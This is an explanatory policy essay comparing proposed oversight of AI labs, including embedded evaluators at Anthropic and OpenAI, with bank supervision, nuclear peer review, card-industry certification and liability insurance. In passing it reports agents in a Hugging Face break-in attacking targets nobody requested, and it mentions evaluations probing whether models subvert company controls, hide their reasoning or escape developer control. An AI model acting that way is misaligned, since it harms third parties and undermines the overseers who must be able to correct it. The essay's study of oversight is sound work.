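No team of examiners can review every loan, so supervisors expect a bank to check itself. Large banks divide the job into three lines of defense. The first is the business units, which take risks and are responsible for managing them. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the business units' decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to a committee of the board rather than to the managers it audits. Examiners test all three, often by repeating a sample of the auditors' work, and can then spend less time where the bank's own checks are good.

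In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed the same structure for AI companies. Research and product teams would form the first line. A risk team would form the second, with help from specialists in areas such as law and security, and internal auditors would form the third. Schuett thought this would expose risks that nobody was responsible for and give directors a source of information besides the managers they oversee. Few empirical studies have tested how well the model works, even in banking. Some large banks nearly collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis even though they already had risk departments and internal auditors.

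Banks also use mathematical models to set prices and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cause all three lines to miss a danger. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance that asked banks to keep a list of their models and have each one validated by people who did not build it. Validators would check whether the model's theory and data made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge" and wrote that it depends on the challenger's incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on approving the model, and too little influence if managers can ignore them.

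In January 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose in a day, after the bank's own reviewers approved it. The model cut the estimate roughly in half while the traders were building up a very large position in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when borrowers default. The unit went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank later found that staff had run the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the market look calmer than it was.

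The case for on-site supervisors is that they can ask a bank why its measured risk has halved while its bets have grown. An AI lab that replaced a safety test with one its model passed more easily should have to explain itself too. But when JPMorgan's measured risk fell this way in 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank, and they didn't press the question in time.

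The banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 with a more flexible version that excludes generative AI. Some of the old method would still work for labs, especially monitoring models in use. Comparing predictions with outcomes would be harder, because a lab can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its prediction was right.

### Amodei's proposal and the evaluators' conditions

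Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the banking comparison central to the AI debate. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

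Amodei's plan has three steps, and the first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to each company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The later steps depend on the first, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

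Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other labs. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier in general.

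More than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff and direct contact with the board. It says evaluators should have editorial control, although a company could temporarily redact some information to protect interests such as intellectual property and security. It also calls for protection from lawsuits and for funding that continues even if evaluators reach an unwelcome conclusion.

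Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, a lab might claim that its training did not reward a model for undermining its safeguards, and evaluators would look through training data and early versions of the model for evidence to the contrary. Working from claims makes an open-ended assignment manageable, but evaluators also need some freedom to look for dangers the developer has not thought to make a claim about. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or money, or if their findings don't affect decisions.

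How long evaluators stay also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would initially cover how agents inside the company are monitored, what permissions those agents have and whether models behave as intended. GovAI also sees a security benefit, because evaluators can study sensitive material on the developer's own systems without taking copies away.

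Despite that benefit, each outsider given an employee's access is another potential insider threat. METR, the evaluator that Amodei named in his essay, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's own computers. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes the METR team's access as employee-like. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, which Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) treats as the main news, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less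 access and weaker rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a project that ran from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

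They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

Outsiders would have struggled to make that estimate without internal data. But Amodei had announced in September that AI was speeding up AI research, so the finding supported what Anthropic was telling the public. It didn't show what would happen if METR found something that threatened a launch.

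The terms of this assessment also let Anthropic redact any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

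A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the report and the basis for its redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

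A bank would also refuse to show its examiners' findings to a foreign parliament, and American law would usually forbid it. Secrecy does less harm in banking because the examiners who see the evidence work for an agency that can act on it. METR can only inform people, so each redaction weakens its main source of influence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited assignment:

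- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, and checking whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
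- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests can catch problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one contract in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unsummarized and unfiltered step-by-step reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves each team member. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars publishing results about models used only internally.

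This last restriction withholds from the public much of what it might want to learn from an insider. The full findings will at least go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. Transluce also plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A bank examiner who hears a worrying remark from a trader can demand the records.

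Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of partners, but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the stronger promise from September. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Transluce agrees about the access, describing it as not comparable to an employee's.

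In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This is a serious weakness, because an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to want management told first.

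OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and there is a process for OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. Transluce considers its pilot a first step and plans to return in early 2027 with broader access.

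Access limits can leave a question unanswered even if the company never blocks any part of the report. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models would work against people or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's right to explain such limits is valuable because without it, readers might mistake the lack of a finding for good news.

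### Can METR act as a check?

The bluntest attack on the banking comparison came four days after Altman's pledge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away.

The first charge concerns METR's incentives. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR also refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which has a market value. Gyges traces some of METR's money, including $10 million received through a program at RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. These links don't show that METR has softened any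 finding, but such softening is hard to see from outside, which is why bank examiners have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

METR has in effect replied that it discloses its ties and has never presented itself as a regulator. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably does not depend on one lab's goodwill to survive. It could still lose access to that lab, which may matter more to an evaluator than money.

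Anthropic has hired a second evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture, on quite different terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies will each invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research, by contrast, sees nothing wrong with ordinary fees, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks for the market rate but refuses any payment that depends on the result.

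Who pays for supervision matters less than whether the company can stop paying when it dislikes a finding. National banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees that provide most of the funding for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). But a bank cannot withhold the fee, choose its examiners or hire a friendlier team the next year. It can try to switch to a state charter, which brings different supervisors.

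The comparison with bank supervision weakens Gyges's point about numbers. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, but JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 4,000 for each OCC examiner on site. Six METR staff at Anthropic is a much higher ratio of examiners to employees. The better objection is that bank examiners can build on a bank's internal audits and on methods developed over decades, while METR has to invent its methods as it goes. Its first assessment also used only about half a year of one person's time and addressed a single question.

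The hardest objection to answer is that METR has no legal power. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR can't order the company to do anything. Judged by the 2011 banking guidance, METR has plenty of competence, but its incentives are disputed and its influence depends on publicity and Anthropic's willingness to listen. Amodei has asked for laws requiring embedded evaluators, so he probably didn't offer METR as a permanent substitute for such laws. But his comparison with bank supervisors made the voluntary arrangement sound stronger than it is.

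### Giving evaluators legal power

Anthropic has circulated one version of such a law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess labs periodically. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

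The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice long before anyone can show that a disaster is close. This early pressure is a large part of the benefit implied by Amodei's comparison.

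The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft is probably the proposal that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer's comparison of the bills, it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, much as the Federal Reserve limited the growth of Wells Fargo. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

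| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | SAFE AI Act evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Federal law; can question officers under oath | None; works by agreement | None; work by agreement | Federal law, if Congress passes the bill |
| Access | All of the bank's affairs | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff; no internal Slack | Stationed inside the company; extent depends on the final text |
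| Funding | OCC collects compulsory fees from banks | No cash from Anthropic; free use of its models | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | Depends on the final text |
| Right to publish | Most findings stay secret; formal orders are usually public | Yes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | Yes; OpenAI can seek redactions, and other limits vary by contract | Depends on the final text |
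| Power to stop work | The agency can restrict or close the bank | None | None | The regulator could block a dangerous model |

Government evaluators would have the authority that METR lacks, but they might not have its expertise. A new bank examiner typically needs several years of training to qualify, and an agency hiring AI specialists would be competing with some of the highest-paying employers in the world. Congress could avoid this problem by giving private evaluators legal rights of access and letting a public agency choose them and act on their findings.

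Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic held over that period, the company would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its earlier pace.

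## The case for industry-run certification, peer review and insurance

In a third approach, the industry writes its own standards, certifies the companies that meet them and relies on insurers to charge careless companies more. Part of the appeal is that labs could start checking one another without waiting for Congress. Supporters think labs are well placed to do this because most of the people who understand frontier models work there. They also think it is in labs' own interest, because if one company's model caused a catastrophe, the public would probably turn against all of them, and governments might shut down careful and careless labs alike.

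In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how American nuclear companies came to police themselves after the Three Mile Island accident, and considers the result a surprising success. Industry executives tend to agree. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," said Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, in a 2010 Claims Journal article.

### How nuclear operators review one another

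Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) puts the institute's staff at about 360 and its annual budget at $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. About a third of the technical staff were on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months. In 2006 the industry lent more than 600 other people for short assignments.

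About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people from INPO and other companies' reactors evaluates each plant. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and engineering, and try to judge whether managers put safety first. They compare the plant with INPO's objectives, which often exceed the NRC's requirements. The company receives a written list of the plant's strengths and weaknesses and commits to specific fixes, and the next team checks whether they worked.

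The team also rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The utility's chief executive hears the rating privately at the end of the visit, often along with impressions that are too subjective for the written report. An NRC inspector can usually act only when a rule has been broken, but an experienced operator can tell an executive that the control room has become complacent.

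Chief executives must then attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain their problems and plans to the rest. Morris said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about some of its coal plants. INPO and its members keep the evaluations confidential, and members are expected not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. Executives can speak bluntly because of this confidentiality, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they do.

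INPO has no legal power of its own. If a company ignores it, the institute can complain to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Suspension would hurt mainly because of insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that each reactor site must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for cleanup after an accident. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this insurance, and it reads INPO's evaluations of the plants it covers. A suspended member might therefore lose its insurance, which would put it in violation of federal rules.

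Peach Bottom, which the NRC closed in March 1987 because operators slept on duty, is a good test of this private pressure. In January 1988, INPO's president sent the utility a scathing letter about its management. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29 and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The letter may have contributed to his resignation, but by then the NRC had kept the plant shut for ten months. INPO had evaluated Peach Bottom before the NRC closed it, and those evaluations had not fixed its problems.

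American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also credits later gains to the NRC, the utilities' own safety culture and risk-informed regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

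The NRC has traditionally inspected plants itself, regardless of what INPO finds. In 1991 GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. That separation may be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer inspections. But if peer review works partly because it is backed by a regulator, its success is a poor reason to weaken that regulator.

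### Certification through contracts

Credit card companies rely on contracts instead of peer pressure. The major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 after years of fraud. Its 12 requirements, grouped under six goals, apply to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data.

| Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|
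| Secure the network | 1. Control traffic into and out of the network. 2. Configure every system securely, which includes changing default passwords. |
| Protect card data | 3. Protect stored data. 4. Encrypt data sent over public networks. |
| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Defend against malicious software. 6. Develop and maintain secure software. |
| Control access | 7. Give people only the access their jobs require. 8. Identify every user and verify each login. 9. Restrict physical access. |
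| Monitor and test | 10. Log and review all access. 11. Test defenses regularly. |
| Manage security | 12. Maintain security policies and train staff. |

A merchant that takes more than six million Visa payments a year needs a full annual assessment, in which an assessor approved by the industry's standards council interviews staff, inspects systems and reports on each requirement. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. Many also need a scan every three months, in which an approved company probes their internet-facing systems for known flaws. Mitch and colleagues note that some scanners miss these flaws.

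Visa's contract is usually with the bank that handles a shop's card payments, not with the shop, so Visa penalizes the bank. The bank then recovers the money from the shop under a separate contract. After hackers broke into the payment network of the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13 million. The banks collected the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to recover it. A shop that refuses to comply can also lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive.

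Banks built a similar system around SWIFT, the bank-owned network that carries their payment instructions. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for nearly $1 billion. Most of the requests failed, but the thieves got away with $81 million through the Philippines. They had exploited weak security at one of SWIFT's customers, not in its central network, and the network accepted that customer's messages as genuine.

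SWIFT responded with a security program for all its customers. The first version, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory controls, such as separating payment systems from the rest of a bank's network. Banks initially assessed their own compliance, but since 2021 they have needed an independent assessment, which their internal auditors may carry out. A bank can ask to see another bank's results before doing business with it, and SWIFT can report non-compliant customers to their financial supervisors.

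Banks also use the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which they set up in 1999, to warn one another about attacks. A bank that discovers a new malicious program can send the program's technical signature to thousands of other firms, anonymously if it prefers. An AI lab that discovered a new way to bypass models' safeguards could do the same, though it would risk revealing its own weaknesses to rivals.

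### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles in advance who pays if a reactor harms the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner takes on all the liability and must give up most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Victims therefore do not have to work out which of a plant's suppliers made a mistake.

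The owner of a nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site, the most that insurers offer. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations limits each reactor's share to about $158 million per accident and $24.7 million in any one year. With a possible 5 percent surcharge, the insurance and the owners' payments total about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to give victims more.

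Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $10 billion of damage to the public, or $50 billion.

| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $0 | $33.7 billion |

In the $10 billion case, a company with 20 undamaged reactors in other states would owe $2 billion. The company that caused the accident would lose the plant but owe only $100 million for the failed reactor. The yearly limit would let the owners take just over four years to pay.

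Reddy argues that this sharing gives every owner a stake in the others' safety, and that INPO emerged partly for that reason. But no American accident has cost enough to draw on the shared layer. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, roughly half of what insurers had available. Fear that a second accident would close the whole industry explains INPO's creation at least as well.

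Reddy also credits insurers for sending their own engineers to inspect plants. The premiums they charge probably matter less. The average premium for liability coverage was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a large reactor earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a discount would not change many decisions. But losing coverage could force a plant to close.

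### Versions for AI labs

Mitch and colleagues outline the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO), an AI counterpart to the card industry's system. Labs would join voluntarily but would then have to accept its decisions. Its committees would include AI developers, outside security experts and non-voting government representatives. They would write the standards, accredit auditors and decide which labs pass. A lab would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit, and the result would go into a public registry. A lab that failed and did not fix the problem could lose its certificate and have its violations published.

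Mitch and colleagues rank this plan below SAFE-AI on security and compliance, because strict standards would discourage labs from joining. They also see a possible advantage, because engineers who run these systems may know which inexpensive controls stop the most attacks, and a lab is more likely to take a rule seriously if it helped write it.

The plan lacks the card networks' main source of power, which is that a network like Visa can stop a careless shop from taking its cards. FASSO's committees would include the labs they certify, and labs could keep selling their models without a certificate. Cloud companies and the chipmaker Nvidia do control the computing power that labs need, but labs are among their best customers, and Google is both a cloud company and a lab. Large corporate buyers may be a better source of pressure. If banks and hospitals refused to buy from uncertified labs,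 a certificate would quickly become valuable.

The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes recommended practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That makes it more like the banks' information-sharing center than like INPO, which sends teams to inspect its members and rates them.

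*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes federal certification for labs that manage risk well and document their decisions. Certified labs would get a limit on their liability. The paper cites Price-Anderson as evidence that such limits can persuade companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. That evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because a reactor's owner gets the cap along with a license it needs anyway, so the nuclear case doesn't show whether a cap would attract volunteers. The paper argues more convincingly that labs should remain responsible for harm done by others if poor security made it possible. If someone used a model stolen from a poorly secured lab to carry out an attack, the lab would then pay part of the damages.

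*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes caused by their models, up to a limit, even if nobody could prove negligence. They would also have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents might happen, monitor labs and lobby for stricter rules, since they would be paying for the failures. For losses too large for any private insurer to cover, a second paper by Trout proposes that the government sell the coverage. The government would set each lab's fee by surveying experts about the risk and would spend the proceeds on safety research.

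### Would rival labs police one another?

When utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly in their own territory, so an engineer who visited another company's plant was not helping a competitor. AI labs compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival would see unreleased models and training methods. Labs could hire neutral reviewers instead, but those reviewers would lack some of the current, practical knowledge that makes peer review useful.

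One lab's accident might also help its rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investors evidently did not think one company's failure had ruined the others. A much worse accident might change their minds, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear industry. But the nuclear industry founded INPO after its accident, and an AI catastrophe might do far more damage before AI developers learned from it.

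Karpf thinks monitoring fails unless a government forces it on companies. He compares embedding evaluators at Anthropic to Enron's use of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001. He also predicts that evaluators paid a fifth of what lab engineers earn will end up applying for jobs at the lab. INPO reduces this problem because many of its evaluators have jobs at other utilities to return to. The card networks and SWIFT are better answers to Karpf's main point. They used contracts to impose security checks on thousands of businesses, and could do so because those businesses could not easily leave.

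AI companies can choose not to join an industry-run body, and even nuclear power now has this problem. Camacho reports that of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had explained how it would oversee very small reactors. A company that stays out still benefits from the reputation INPO's members have built, and it can damage that reputation for everyone. Devanney, a critic of INPO, offers a less selfish reason for staying out. He argues that the big utilities control INPO and do not want new competition, and that dues cost a plant about as much as its liability insurance. Small AI developers would have the same suspicion of a body run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

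Cooperation among rivals also carries legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A shared security standard should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because customers need not lose anything. But certification needs enforcement to be effective, and if the leading labs enforced it by persuading cloud companies to turn away uncertified rivals, that could look like an illegal boycott.

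Congress addressed a narrower version of this problem in 2015 with a temporary law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyberattacks for defense. Amodei has asked for a limited antitrust waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

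### The electric grid's switch to mandatory standards

The American electric grid relied on voluntary standards for more than three decades. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in the northeastern US and Canada, utilities set up the organization now known as the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote the operating standards. A failure at one utility can black out its neighbors on a shared grid within minutes, so if shared danger were enough to make companies police themselves, this industry should have managed it.

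NERC could not punish utilities that ignored it, and by the late 1990s it was asking Congress for the authority to do so. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had let grow too tall, while a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. Investigators found that the utility had violated several of NERC's standards. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007.

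The industry kept much of its role. NERC still drafts the standards with help from utilities, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a government agency, must approve them, and NERC can now impose fines. In 2019 it fined one utility $10 million for 127 security violations. The US has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such blackouts are too rare to prove that enforcement is the reason. Enforcement did not make the rules strict. According to Mitch and colleagues, a federal review in 2019 found that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommends.

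INPO and pre-2005 NERC both had expert staff and members whose failures could hurt one another, but a careless member of INPO had more to lose. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO had to worry about its insurance and about the NRC, which could close its plant. A utility that ignored NERC had little to fear until there was a blackout. AI labs today are much closer to the position of those utilities. They have no compulsory insurance and no regulator that licenses them, and a voluntary certificate would not create either.

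### Insuring a risk with no history

Compulsory insurance would give labs more to lose, but insurers would have to set premiums. Reddy notes that nuclear insurers could study stable reactor designs and past incidents, while AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes. It may also be hard to prove that a model caused a harm. If a terrorist used an AI system's advice in one of several steps toward a biological weapon, a court might struggle to determine how much the advice contributed.

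In 1957 insurers had almost no data on reactor accidents, so they pooled their money and offered only $60 million of coverage, and the government promised up to $500 million more. AI insurance could also start small while data is scarce. But small policies would leave most of the damage from a catastrophe uninsured, and insurers would have little reason to worry about damage above their coverage limits.

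A liability cap creates a similar problem for the labs. Once a company knows the most it can owe, it has no financial reason to prevent damage above that amount. The cap may matter little for a small utility, because a huge accident would bankrupt it anyway. The largest AI companies are much richer. The six that signed the White House Accord could match the nuclear industry's shared layer by paying about $2.5 billion each, and several could pay far more, so a cap at the nuclear level would mainly protect their shareholders.

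In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage would prefer federal fines for companies that break safety standards and lower insurance premiums for those that exceed them. He doubts that cyber insurance, the nearest existing product, has been a great success.

Labs already face some liability. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Voluntary standards can matter in negligence cases. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owner was negligent for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. By the same logic, a lab could still lose in court after following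 weak industry standards, and would have a harder time defending itself if it had ignored good ones. No law caps what OpenAI might owe, and a judgment against it would give insurers some of the evidence they lack about what such failures cost.

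## The case against borrowing from nuclear power and banking

Some critics object to all of these plans, arguing that AI differs too much from reactors and banks for the same rules to work. Many also think the rules weren't worth their cost even in those industries, especially in nuclear power, where construction costs soared as regulation grew.

### How AI differs from a reactor or a bank

A commercial nuclear reactor makes heat to generate electricity, whereas one AI model can write advertisements, find software flaws and help design drugs, and its developer cannot foresee every use. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Kahn and Horowitz argue that basing policy for such a general-purpose technology on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed". They think the analogy makes people expect too much from efforts to stop models from spreading,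 and draws attention to weapons instead of economic benefits.

A reactor accident starts at the plant, where an inspector can look for its causes. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) points out that much of the damage from AI instead happens after release, when people use a model for malicious ends. She quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in nuclear weapons to the release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

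Gibbons mainly worries about comparisons with the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with threats from advanced AI, and a wartime race to build a weapon is a poor model for that.

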